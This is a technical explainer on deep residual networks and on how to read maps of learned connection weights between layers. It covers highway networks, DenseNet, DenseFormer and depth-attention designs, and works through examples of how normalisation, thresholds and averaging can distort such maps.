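# What learned connection weights between layers reveal about how deep residual networks use their depth

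## How a residual network combines its layers

A residual network is a neural network in which every layer adds its result to a running sum that passes from the first layer to the last. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying pictures, and nearly all large language models still connect their layers this way (Han, Chai and colleagues, *M3Former*, 2026). The standard design gives every layer's result equal weight. Some newer designs learn a number for each pair of layers that sets how much the later one should draw on the earlier one. When these numbers are arranged in a matrix, some rows are full of large entries and others are nearly empty. Whether the full rows show heavy use of earlier layers and the nearly empty ones show spare capacity depends on what the numbers multiply.

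### Layers, embeddings and transformers

Neural networks work on vectors, which are lists of numbers. A layer turns one vector into another by multiplying it by matrices of learned parameters and applying a simple non-linear function along the way. A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding, in a learned table. The layers then modify this vector one after another, and the model predicts the next token from the final version.

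Most language models are transformers, and each transformer layer has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each token's vector on its own. Each sublayer adds to the running sum separately, so *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts 2L additions in a network of L layers. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) instead calls each sublayer a layer. A map with 32 rows can therefore belong to a network of 32 layers or 16, depending on what the paper calls a layer.

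### Why deep stacks needed a running sum

In a plain stack, which lacks the sum, each layer receives only the output of the layer below it. Adding layers to such a stack can make it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, He and colleagues got a higher error from 56 plain layers than from 20. The error was higher on the training images too, which rules out overfitting. A 56-layer network could match a good 20-layer network by copying its layers and using the other 36 to pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution. On the larger ImageNet collection, 18 plain layers misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and 34 layers misclassified 28.54%.

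A common explanation for why deep plain networks train poorly is that the gradient, which training uses to work out how to change each parameter, becomes far too small or far too large in the early layers. The gradient for an early layer is a product with one factor for every layer above it. Fifty factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.005, and fifty factors of 1.1 to about 117. He and colleagues thought this was an unlikely cause in their own networks, because they rescaled the signals between layers and measured healthy gradients. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason for later study.

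Their remedy was to have each layer compute a correction to its input. Write $h_l$ for the running sum after layer $l$, with $h_0$ for the embedding. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_{l+1}(h_l)$$

where $F_{l+1}$ is whatever the next layer computes. The amount it adds, $v_{l+1} = F_{l+1}(h_l)$, is that layer's update. If nothing needs changing, training only has to push the update towards zero, which He and colleagues expected to be easier than teaching a stack of non-linear layers to reproduce its input. The shortcut adds no parameters. With it the error of the 34-layer ImageNet network fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network barely moved (27.88%).

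Substituting the rule into itself gives

$$h_l = h_0 + v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_l$$

so the next layer reads the embedding plus all earlier updates, each with weight 1. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, set this unrolled sum against the plain stack, whose output is a long chain of multiplications. The gradient takes the same additive shape. One part of it reaches every layer directly from the top, whatever the layers in between do to the rest. Researchers now usually call the running sum the residual stream.

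### Normalisation, and a sum that grows

Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which brings a vector to a standard size: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale. (RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction.) The operation can sit in two places around a sublayer $F$:

- post-norm: $h_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(h_l + F(h_l))$
- pre-norm: $h_{l+1} = h_l + F(\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$

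Post-norm rescales the sum after each addition, so every later normalisation also rescales earlier updates, and their weights in the sum do not stay at 1. Pre-norm normalises only the copy of the sum used as input to the sublayer and does not rescale the sum itself.

*Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the two placements on English–German translation, varying the depth of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the original sentence. With six encoder layers, post-norm scored 27.5 and pre-norm 27.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations; higher is better. With 20 layers, the post-norm model failed to train, while the pre-norm model scored 28.9. Pre-norm has since become the default in large language models (*SiameseNorm*, 2026).

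The drawback is that nothing keeps the sum at a fixed size. Adding an update $v$ to a sum $h$ gives a vector whose squared length is $|h|^2 + |v|^2 + 2\,h \cdot v$, so the sum gets longer unless the update points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this as a geometric bias towards growth, which is strong when updates line up with the sum. Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1. After 24 updates at right angles to one another and to the embedding, the sum has length 5, and the next update is a fifth as long as the sum. If they all point the same way, the sum has length 25, and the next update is a twenty-fifth as long. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes growth in proportion to the number of layers, as in the second case.

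Each sublayer normalises its input, so the size of the stream is "close to free in the forward direction", in the words of *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). But as the stream grows, each new update has less effect, because adding a short vector to a long one barely changes its direction, and normalisation leaves the next sublayer with little besides direction. Deep layers can compensate by producing longer updates, as the Kimi Team observed in the standard version of a 48-billion-parameter language model. However, a layer's normalised input doesn't show how long the stream is for a particular token, so the layer can match that length only on average.

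Layers can therefore differ in influence even in the standard design, which gives their outputs equal weight. *LayerRoPE* (2026) sorts the existing remedies into two groups. The first shrinks what enters or leaves the residual stream. The second changes the residual path itself, and includes designs that replace the fixed weights of 1 in the sum with learned weights.

### From unit weights to a weight matrix

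Zhang (2026), in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures*, points to an asymmetry in the standard transformer. Across the tokens of a text, attention decides afresh each time what to mix with what. Across depth, the network just adds. The general alternative gives layer $l$ the input

$$x_l = w_{l,0}\,s_0 + w_{l,1}\,s_1 + \dots + w_{l,l-1}\,s_{l-1}$$

where each $s_i$ is a source, an earlier output that the layer can draw on, and $w_{l,i}$ is the connection weight on it. Put the weights in a matrix with one row per receiving layer and one column per source, and everything above the diagonal is empty, because a layer cannot read an output that does not exist yet. Mathematicians call such a matrix lower-triangular. For a standard residual network with four layers it looks like this:

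| Receiving layer | Embedding | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weight map shows the matrix with colours in place of numbers. Large models have used learned versions of the matrix. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter language model that recalculates the weights on the outputs of its earlier layers for each token.

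Changing the weights from 1 can make a network perform much worse. In 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues tested a 110-layer image network, built from 54 residual units of two layers each, which had a test error of 6.61% with ordinary shortcuts. When they halved the running sum before every addition, the error stayed above 20%, which they counted as a failure. In the unrolled sum, the last update has weight 1, the one before it 1/2, the next 1/4, and the original input only about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. These weights are approximate because the network also applied a non-linear function after each addition. Halving the updates as well let the network train, but only to an error of 12.35%.

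They also tried a learned factor on the shortcut, a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The network ended at 12.86% error when the gate started half open and 6.91% when it started almost fully open. In both cases the network could have learned to hold the gate open and come close to the ordinary shortcut, so the gap comes from training and not from what the network can represent. Because the starting point affects which weights training reaches, some of what a map of learned weights shows may be left over from the start. Han and colleagues start their network as an exact residual network, while the one in *Attention Residuals* starts from an equal average over all sources.

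### Four choices that change what an entry means

The columns of the matrix can represent different kinds of source, and *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) treats the choice as critical to the design. A layer may receive the separate updates or the running sums after earlier layers, each of which already contains the updates before it. If the columns are running sums, the all-ones matrix above becomes a matrix with a single 1 per row. Other designs save memory by adding up several neighbouring updates and providing only the total. The Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model has 54 sublayers but ten sources, namely nine such totals and the embedding. Networks with several parallel residual streams do not retain the individual outputs, as *Depth Memory* (2026) observes, so finding the entry for a single layer requires calculating it from the chain of mixing steps.

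The weights may be fixed or depend on the input. Fixed weights stay the same for every text once training ends, and the map shows them directly. Input-dependent weights differ for each token, so a single map usually shows their average. An average of 0.1 may describe a connection with a weight of 0.1 for every token, or a very different one with a weight of 1 for one token in ten and 0 for the rest.

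Some designs permit negative weights, so a layer can subtract an earlier output or add it. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over mixtures that can only add. Negative weights also make a map of the weights harder to read. A strongly negative entry represents a strong connection, and averaging over tokens can hide strong connections, since a weight of +0.5 for half the tokens and −0.5 for the other half averages to zero.

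The remaining choice is whether each row must sum to one. Designs that impose this mostly use the softmax, which turns any list of scores $a_i$ into shares $e^{a_i} / \sum_j e^{a_j}$. These shares are always positive, so the softmax also rules out negative weights, which the sum constraint alone would allow (1.5 and −0.5 sum to one). Under a softmax over earlier layers, or depth attention, one source's share can grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. Whether a share is large depends on the number of sources, since equal shares are 0.2 with five sources and 0.02 with fifty. In layer 1, the embedding always has a share of 1 because it is the only source.

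### What a dense row could mean

There is a decent argument that a layer whose row has twenty large entries needs all twenty of the corresponding earlier layers, because training could have shrunk any of those entries but left them large.

Every standard residual network has the all-ones matrix, which is as dense as a matrix of this kind can be, whether or not the network could work without half its layers. The designers set those entries to one, so they carry less information than learned entries would. How much learned entries reveal also depends on the vectors they multiply. A weight of 1 on a very short update can contribute less than a weight of 0.1 on an update twenty times as long. If two sources are almost identical and each has a weight of 0.5, removing one and doubling the other's weight would barely change the layer's input. A source with no direct weight in a row may still affect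 that layer through the layers in between, which used it to compute their own updates.

Deciding between these cases requires an ablation, removing or replacing part of a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs. Translation is usually scored with BLEU, and language models often with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter standard transformer that Han and colleagues trained for comparison scored 8.33 on web text that was not in its training data.

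Ablating a connection shows how much one trained network relies on it. Training a new network without the connection, as He and colleagues did when they altered their shortcuts, shows whether a network can learn to work without it. The two tests can give different results for the same connection, since a network that never had it may learn another route.

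## Turning learned weights into a readable map

Most published weight maps are coloured triangles with the layers along two sides, but two maps that look alike can show different quantities. To make a map, researchers collect the weights, decide what the columns stand for, adjust for the sizes of the sources, average over tokens or training runs, blank out the small entries and draw what remains. Nearly all of these steps can make a dense row look sparse, or the reverse, without any change to the network.

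### Collecting the weights

Fixed weights are ordinary trained parameters, so anyone with a copy of the network can print them. *DenseFormer* (Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model in which each block (the paper's name for a transformer layer) receives a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier block outputs. The sum after block $i$ has $i+1$ weights, so a network of $d$ blocks has $d(d+3)/2$ of these weights, or 1,224 for 48 blocks.

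Papers lay out the map differently, so their row numbers can't be compared directly. DenseFormer's row 10 is the mixture after block 10, which block 11 receives. Wang and colleagues number mixtures by the receiving layer, so the same mixture would be row 11 in their translation encoder. DenseFormer's last row feeds no block, because the model predicts the next token from it. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) swaps the axes and gives each receiving sublayer a column. In its design, a sublayer also receives what sublayers at its own depth or deeper produced for the previous token, so its triangle covers those sources instead of the usual shallower ones.

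Input-dependent weights exist only while the network runs, so researchers have to feed it text and record them. *MUDDFormer* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model in which a small network computes connection weights from each token's current state, and the model adds a fixed weight learned in training to each one. A map of the fixed weights alone would omit the small network's contribution, which might not average to zero. The model also computes separate weights for four inputs to each layer: the residual stream, and the queries, keys and values that attention uses to mix tokens. One trained network therefore needs four maps, and a 32-layer version produces over 2,000 weights for every token.

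The map can depend on the text and tokens used to measure the weights. Xiao and colleagues analysed a trained model on 1,024 random sequences of 2,048 tokens, about two million tokens in all. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* averages over several sequences of the same length and plots the attention and feed-forward sublayers separately. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports averages at the final answer token, using only examples that the model solved correctly.

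Averaging the weights over running text shows how the network usually mixes its layers, with common words counting most because they supply most of the tokens. Averaging only at the answer token shows how the network mixes its layers when it produces an answer. If only solved examples are kept, the average also leaves out how the weights behave when the model fails. The running-text and answer-token averages need not agree, so a map should come with a description of the tokens used to make it.

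### States or updates

A standard residual network's map is a full triangle of ones when the weights apply to layer updates, and an identity matrix when they apply to states, which are running sums of those updates. DenseFormer and the translation encoder both use states, so their maps show how much each layer draws on earlier running sums. These maps must be converted to show how much of each update reaches a layer's input.

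For DenseFormer, the conversion follows from the definitions. Write $X_j$ for the state after block $j$, $Y_i$ for the mixture after block $i$, and $a(i,j)$ for the connection weight on $X_j$:

$$Y_i = a(i,0)\,X_0 + a(i,1)\,X_1 + \dots + a(i,i)\,X_i$$

Block $j$ receives $Y_{j-1}$ and adds its update $v_j$, so $X_j = Y_{j-1} + v_j$. The embedding starts everything off: $X_0 = Y_0 = v_0$. Now let $C(i,k)$ be the total weight on $v_k$ in the mixture $Y_i$. Part of this total is the direct weight $a(i,k)$, because $X_k$ contains $v_k$ once. The rest comes from later states. Each $X_j$ with $j > k$ contains $Y_{j-1}$, which already contains $v_k$ with weight $C(j-1,k)$. Adding the parts gives

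$$C(i,k) = a(i,k) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{i} a(i,j)\,C(j-1,k)$$

with $C(0,0) = 1$. If $a$ is the identity matrix, every total comes out as 1, which is the full triangle again.

This example uses three blocks and invented weights. The direct weights are (0.2, 1) after block 1, (0, 0.5, 1) after block 2 and (−0.5, 0, 0, 1) after block 3. Each cell shows the direct weight on a state, followed by the total weight on the embedding or update that the state introduced.

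| Mixture after | Embedding | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.2 → 1.2 | 1 → 1 | | |
| Block 2 | 0 → 1.7 | 0.5 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 | |
| Block 3 | −0.5 → 1.2 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

After block 1, the embedding has a direct weight of 0.2, and the state after that block also contains it once, for a total of 1.2. After block 2, its direct weight is zero, but the mixture includes half of the first state, which contains the embedding once, and all of the second state, which contains it 1.2 times. The total is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. After block 3, the direct weight is −0.5, so a map of direct weights would show the network subtracting the embedding. But the third state contains it 1.7 times, so the total is still 1.2. The total would be negative only if the direct weight were below −1.7.

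A direct weight can therefore be zero or negative even when the total is large and positive. This is relevant to DenseFormer's own maps, whose late rows have negative weights on the embedding.

The total weights show what a layer's input consists of, while the direct weights are the ones to set to zero when cutting a connection. Cutting a connection also changes the totals in later rows. In the example, setting the 0.5 to zero lowers the embedding's total after block 3 from 1.2 to 0.7, even though the direct weights in that row stay the same. Each map can be converted into the other, so publishing only one loses no information, provided the caption identifies which weights it shows.

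Total weights still leave out the embedding's indirect influence through the updates that later blocks compute from it.

Other designs need a modified conversion. In MUDDFormer, a layer adds its update only to the residual mixture, so converting the query, key and value mixtures requires the residual map's totals for the later states they contain. The translation encoder applies layer normalisation to each state before multiplying it by its weight. Normalisation rescales each token's vector by a different amount, so a single table of fixed totals can't describe that network exactly.

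Even maps of nominally the same design may have different columns. *Depth Memory* writes Attention Residuals with the embedding and separate updates as sources, while *Delta Attention Residuals* tests its own reimplementation under the same name, with states as sources. If each state is a plain running sum of the embedding and the updates so far, a row with equal weights on the states gives earlier updates more total weight. For example, suppose a layer gives a weight of 0.2 to each of five states. The embedding is in all five, so its total weight is 1. The first update is in four, so its total is 0.8, and the next three updates have totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

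*Delta Attention Residuals* also proposes a design that weights each update by its share and adds the result to the ordinary running sum. An update's total weight is then 1 plus its share. An update with a share of 0.6 has a total weight of 1.6, about 1.6 times the 1.02 of an update with a share of 0.02. If the shares replaced the running sum, the first update would count 30 times as much as the second.

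### Correcting for the size of the sources

Each source contributes its weight times its vector, so weights can be compared directly only if the vectors have similar lengths. The same problem arose earlier in ordinary attention, which takes a weighted sum over tokens. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) compared the weights with the lengths of the weighted vectors in BERT, a language model with 12 layers. BERT gives large attention weights to a special token that separates passages of text, but the vectors behind those weights were short, so the token contributed little as measured by weighted length. The rank correlation between weight and vector length for this token was −0.69 (−1 would mean that a larger weight always went with a shorter vector). In a German–English translation model, the weighted lengths also matched words to their translations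 more accurately than the weights did. The same arithmetic applies to a weighted sum across depth, but these results don't show that weights and lengths offset each other there.

Papers on connection weights have handled the size of the states in three ways. Wang and colleagues normalise each state to a standard size before weighting it, so the weights along a row can be compared, except for the effect of the normalisation's learned scale. This normalisation can't be applied afterwards to the map of a network trained without it, because that network would have learned its weights for states of other sizes.

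Xiao and colleagues leave the sources as they are and rescale the map by the average length of each layer's state. This works well when a source has roughly the same length for every token, but it can mislead when weight and length vary together, as they did for BERT's separator. Suppose a source has length 1 and weight 0.8 for half the tokens, and length 9 and weight 0.2 for the other half. The average weight is 0.5 and the average length is 5, so the rescaled entry is 2.5. The actual contributions have lengths 0.8 and 1.8, which average 1.3. Recording the length of each weighted vector while the model runs avoids this problem but takes more computation.

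Pagliardini and colleagues plot the raw weights, and their sources are not normalised. A larger weight within a row therefore doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution, because the source vectors can differ in size. Comparisons down a column are safer, because every weight in a column multiplies the same vector. If the weight on block 5 is 0.4 in one row and 0.1 in another, the first mixture contains four times as much of that state, though the state may still make up a smaller share of the first mixture than of the second.

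In depth attention, a source's weight alone does not show how much it contributes. In the formula that *Depth Memory* gives for Attention Residuals, the network normalises each source to compute the scores but then takes a weighted sum of the original vectors, so a source's length affects its contribution but not its weight. Lengths are likely to differ when the sources are block summaries, because a sum of several sublayer outputs is longer than a single output unless they largely cancel. The column for the current block is even harder to interpret. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* describes that block's summary as holding only the outputs added since the last completed block, so the column represents a different vector in each row.

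Correcting for length does not account for cancellation. If a row has weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring states of a standard running sum, those weights would be among the strongest entries on a map. But the two states differ by one update, so subtracting them leaves only that update. Converting to total weights reveals this kind of cancellation, but not cancellation between separate updates that point in opposite directions.

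One way to handle both size and cancellation is to measure how far each contribution points along the final mixture. If the mixture is $x = \sum_i w_i s_i$, the quantity

$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, s_i \cdot x}{|x|^2}$$

sums to one over all sources and is negative for a source that pushes against the result. Take three contributions in the plane: (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), and the values of $p$ are 1.5, −1 and 0.5. By length, the last is the weakest of the three, yet it provides half of the mixture. The measure has a drawback too. A contribution at right angles to the mixture gets a value of zero, even if the network would behave differently without it.

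### Averaging over tokens and training runs

When weights depend on the input, a map needs to show their spread as well as their mean, because a steady weak connection and an occasional strong one can have the same mean. Xiao and colleagues therefore draw two maps for each of the four inputs, one of the mean and one of the standard deviation. A large standard deviation doesn't show what makes the weight vary, which might be the word, its position or the kind of text. Finding out requires separate averages for each.

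Weights that are fixed across tokens can still differ between training runs, because networks with the same design start from different random numbers, set by a seed. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged their maps over three seeds and reported that the patterns were very consistent. Wang and colleagues show the weights of a single 30-layer model.

Averaging over seeds makes accidental features fainter, but it can also create features that no network has. If one run has a strong connection from layer 10 and another has it from layer 11, the average shows two connections of half the strength. Showing the runs side by side, or adding the standard deviation over seeds, would reveal this. Parallel residual streams are worse suited to averaging because their numbering may be arbitrary. Stream 2 in one run might have the same function as stream 3 in another, and the average would then mix unrelated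 entries.

The spread of weights over tokens shows how one network reacts to its input, while the spread over seeds shows how far a pattern depends on randomness in training. They belong in separate maps because a network whose weights vary enormously between tokens could still learn the same behaviour in every run.

### Thresholds and the 1/n artefact

Many maps have a few large weights and many small ones, and hiding the small ones makes the map easier to read. Wang and colleagues hid every weight with an absolute value below 0.1 or below 5% of the largest in its row. If failing either test is enough to hide a weight, the 0.1 cut-off accounts for nearly all the hidden weights, because 5% of the largest weight exceeds 0.1 only in rows where the largest weight exceeds 2.

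A fixed cut-off causes problems when the weights in each row must sum to a fixed total. If $n$ equal weights sum to one, each is $1/n$, which reaches 0.1 only for $n \le 10$. In a map with 30 rows, where row $n$ has $n$ equally weighted sources, a cut-off of 0.1 keeps every entry in the first ten rows and none in the other twenty, or 55 of the 465 entries. The map then looks dense for early layers and blank for late ones, even though every layer uses all its sources equally. A cut-off at 5% of each row's largest weight keeps all 465 entries.

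The blank rows can have the same effect as rows full of ones. In Attention Residuals, each sublayer normalises its mixture before using it, so dividing the whole mixture by $n$ does not change the normalised vector. Equal shares over the separate updates therefore give each sublayer the same input as a standard pre-norm network, where every weight is 1. The 0.1 rule would show the standard network's map as completely full and the equal-share map as mostly empty.

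This argument depends on the design. In DenseFormer, the mixture also serves as the running sum to which the next block adds its update. Halving a whole row of weights halves the contribution of everything earlier relative to that update, so the row's overall size matters.

The weights in the translation encoder don't have to sum to one, so the artefact doesn't necessarily appear there. It appears to the extent that later rows have smaller weights simply because they have more of them. Dividing each row by its average absolute weight and redrawing the map would test this. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained a 20-layer encoder with every weight fixed at roughly one over the number of sources. Under the 0.1 rule, that network's map would be dense at the top and empty at the bottom, even though its fixed weights favour no source over another.

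A single row shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose a layer has twelve sources. One has a share of 0.30, five have 0.09 each, four have 0.05 each, and the last two have 0.03 and 0.02. The 0.1 rule keeps one entry and hides 70% of the total weight. The relative rule sets the bar at 0.015 and keeps all twelve. The effective source count, which is one divided by the sum of squared shares, lies in between:

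$$\frac{1}{0.30^2 + 5 \times 0.09^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2 + 0.03^2 + 0.02^2} = \frac{1}{0.1418} \approx 7.1$$

The row is about as concentrated as one with seven equal sources. Neither drawing conveys this.

Relative rules also have a weakness, because one exceptional entry raises the threshold for its whole row. A largest weight of 4 would hide everything below 0.2. Another rule compares each entry's share with the share it would have if all 12 were equal, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. In the example, this keeps six entries, the 0.30 and the five at 0.09. Any rule imposes a cutoff on a continuous range, so it helps to print the fraction of the row's total that the rule hid.

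### Drawing the map

A cell may be blank because the source doesn't exist yet, the design forbids the connection, the threshold removed a small weight, or the learned weight is close to zero. Some versions of DenseFormer mix only after every fifth block, and then include only every fourth block output, so about 95% of the possible connections are missing by design, not because training made their weights small. *Attention Latent Feedback* uses hatching for sources that a sublayer can't reach, which at least separates them from weak connections.

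Signed weights need a colour scale centred on zero. Plotting absolute values shows how strong a connection is but hides whether it adds or subtracts. When the weights start as an identity matrix, as in DenseFormer, a third option is to subtract that matrix before plotting. The map then shows only what training changed, and the diagonal no longer takes up most of the colour range.

### Summary numbers and what to compare them with

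The effective source count summarizes a row in one number, but the result depends on whether the shares are averaged before the count is computed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, apply it to the four parallel residual streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large language model. They recorded the weights on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, averaged the shares within each sequence, computed the count for each sequence and then averaged the counts. If each token used exactly one stream and the tokens were split evenly among the four, this procedure would give a count of 4, whereas computing the count for each token first would give 1.

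Zhao and colleagues guard against this confusion with a measure they call winner consistency. They find the source with the largest share for each token, the "winner", and then calculate the fraction of tokens in the sequence that have the most common winner. In the example it would be 0.25, the lowest possible value for four streams, which shows that the count of 4 reflects differences between tokens. Averaging the shares first can also lower the count. If one token uses a single source and another spreads its weight equally over ten, their counts average 5.5, but the count for their averaged shares is about 3.1.

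The effective count assumes non-negative shares that sum to one. Signed weights can be converted to shares by dividing their absolute values by the sum of those values, but the count then depends on the convention for the columns. In the last row of the three-block example, the direct weights of (−0.5, 0, 0, 1) give an effective count of 1.8, while the total weights of (1.2, 1.5, 1, 1) give 3.9 for the same layer.

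Summaries also need a baseline, because equal shares shrink as sources are added. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) measures a 0.6-billion-parameter model with depth attention and finds that the top source receives 0.643 of the weight, averaged over 56 sublayers, compared with 0.245 if all sources had equal shares. The top share cannot fall below the equal share, so even random differences between sources would raise it. Training started from exactly equal shares in this model, so all of the excess arose during training.

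Comparing learned weights with equal weights can reverse an apparent trend. *Attention Latent Feedback* adds up the weight that each sublayer gives to the four nearest sources it can read. This total falls from 73% in a model with 8 blocks to 68% with 10 and 64% with 12. With equal weights, it would fall faster, from 46% to 38% and 32%, because deeper models have more sources to read. Relative to that baseline, the preference for nearby sources grows with depth, from 1.6 to 2 times the equal share.

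Column totals are easy to misread for a related reason. In the usual triangle, every layer can read the embedding, but only the last layer can read the newest source. If each row of a 30-row map splits its weight equally among its available sources, the embedding's column adds up to $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/30$, or about 4.0, and the last column to 1/30. The embedding therefore receives about 120 times as much weight even though no row favours it. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, deep outputs have the most readers instead, so the paper recalculates its totals with equal shares as a baseline. In its largest model, the average source depth is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the deepest sublayer, against 0.70 under equal shares. Although the raw average is slightly past the middle of the network, the learned weights put more weight on shallow sources than equal shares would.

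## Early maps from image networks

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers mapped the learned connections between layers in networks that classify small images. These maps are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were tiny by current standards and had a much simpler task than language models. But the work led to two rival accounts of how networks use depth. In one, later layers reuse distinct features computed by early layers. In the other, each layer makes a small correction to a shared estimate, and many of these corrections are interchangeable.

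### Gates in highway networks

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, described the highway network, a forerunner of the residual network. Each layer computes

$$y = H(x) \cdot T(x) + x \cdot (1 - T(x))$$

where $H(x)$ is the newly computed vector and $T(x)$ holds one gate between 0 and 1 for every entry of that vector. A gate near 0 copies the old entry, and a gate near 1 replaces it. The gate depends on the input and on a learned bias, and training starts with negative biases, so that every layer begins by mostly copying.

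Unrolling the formula turns the gates into connection weights. In each entry of the state after layer $l$, the result of layer $j$ has weight $T_j(1-T_{j+1})\cdots(1-T_l)$. These weights and the weight of the original input sum to one. If every gate were 0.1, the newest result would have a weight of 0.1 and the result from ten layers earlier about 0.035.

Srivastava and colleagues plotted the gates of two networks with 50 hidden layers, one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The biases started at −2 and −4, which on their own would give gates of about 0.12 and 0.02, and most of them fell further during training. In the CIFAR-100 network, the early layers had the most negative biases but the most open gates on average, so using the biases alone to rank the layers by openness would have given roughly the reverse order. For any single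 picture only a few gates opened, and different pictures opened different ones, so the low biases had made the gates selective without shutting them.

They also plotted each layer's output for one image. Most entries stayed constant over many layers, appearing as long stripes in the plot. Most of the change came in about the first 15 layers for MNIST and the first 40 for CIFAR-100. These boundaries are rough. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), an earlier workshop version, put them at about 10 and 30.

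To find out which layers mattered, Srivastava and colleagues closed one layer at a time, forcing all its gates to zero so that it only copied its input, and measured the error on the full training set. In the MNIST network, closing any of the early layers raised the error significantly, while closing any one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. They concluded that about 60% of the layers did not contribute to the result. In the CIFAR-100 network, closing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably raised the error.

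The layers that changed the stripes in the plots were also the ones the network needed in the ablation. However, closing layers one at a time doesn't show that the MNIST network would still work with thirty closed at once. The test also can't identify which later layers relied on the closed layer's result, because it removes that result from every later state.

### The DenseNet heat map

A highway layer still mixes everything into one vector. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, kept the outputs apart. Their design, DenseNet, gives each layer all the earlier outputs side by side:

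$$x_l = H_l([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{l-1}])$$

Each layer outputs feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture a learned filter responds. Unlike the translation encoder in the next section, these networks have no single number that multiplies a source layer's whole output, so the strength of a connection has to be measured from the filters.

Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 in which each ordinary layer produces 12 feature maps. The network has three groups of 12 layers, called dense blocks, separated by transition layers that shrink the image. Each filter has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for every input map, so the connection from one ordinary layer to another has 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296 weights. The heat map shows the average of their absolute values as a single cell. According to *Sparsely Aggregated Convolutional Networks* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues,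 2018), the values were also rescaled to between 0 and 1 for each receiving layer, so colours are comparable only among sources feeding the same layer.

The map showed layers spreading their weight over many sources in their block, including very early ones. Huang and colleagues inferred that deep layers directly use early features. The transition layers and the final classifier also spread their weight over their whole block, but the classifier put more on the last few layers, which suggested that some high-level features appear only late. In the second and third blocks, every layer gave the least weight to the output of the preceding transition layer, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that many of those features were redundant.

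That last inference needs care, because the map shows the average weight per feature map. In this network the first transition layer passes on 160 feature maps, while an ordinary layer passes on 12. Even if the transition layer's average weight were a third of an ordinary layer's, its total weight would be more than four times as large. It is also the only route from the first block to the second, so the network could not work without it. Individual feature maps may still be redundant. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), the journal version of the paper, reports no significant difference between larger networks whose transition layers kept 30%, 50% or 70% of the feature maps.

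The filter weights also leave out a learned scale. Before each convolution, DenseNet normalises every incoming feature map and multiplies it by a number that the receiving layer learns for itself. According to the journal version, one layer can scale a feature up while the next scales it down. A connection with a small filter weight can therefore be strong if the scale is large, just as it can if the source's output is large.

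### Training with fewer connections

Zhu and colleagues instead stressed that many weights in the same heat map were close to zero and that the weights tended to shrink with distance. They concluded that DenseNet was carrying unnecessary features, and trained a version in which each layer takes input only from sources at exponentially growing distances, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers back.

On ImageNet, removing these connections from a 201-layer DenseNet cut its parameters from 20.0 to 7.2 million and raised its error from 22.6% to 23.6%. Widening the layers from 32 to 48 maps each lowered the error to 22.7%, with 14.9 million parameters. The connections helped accuracy, but wider layers could make up for almost all of the loss with fewer parameters than the original network.

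In the sparse network's map, nearly all the remaining connections were strong relative to the others in their layer, and connection strength no longer declined with distance. A distant source in the original DenseNet may therefore have received a small weight because similar sources were nearby, so the small weight doesn't show that the distant source was useless.

The journal version of the DenseNet paper reported less favourable results from removing connections. When each layer received input from only the previous 4, 8 or 12 layers, the error rose, and the deepest networks no longer trained well. Connecting each layer only to those 1, 2, 4 and 8 layers back also worked less well than full connectivity, especially in larger models. That comparison varied network depth, whereas Zhu and colleagues also widened the layers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

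*Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* treats the failure of short windows as evidence that deep layers need early features. But the networks may simply have become harder to train, because short windows remove the long connections that give the gradient a shorter path back to early layers. Training error rose along with validation error, which is consistent with this explanation.

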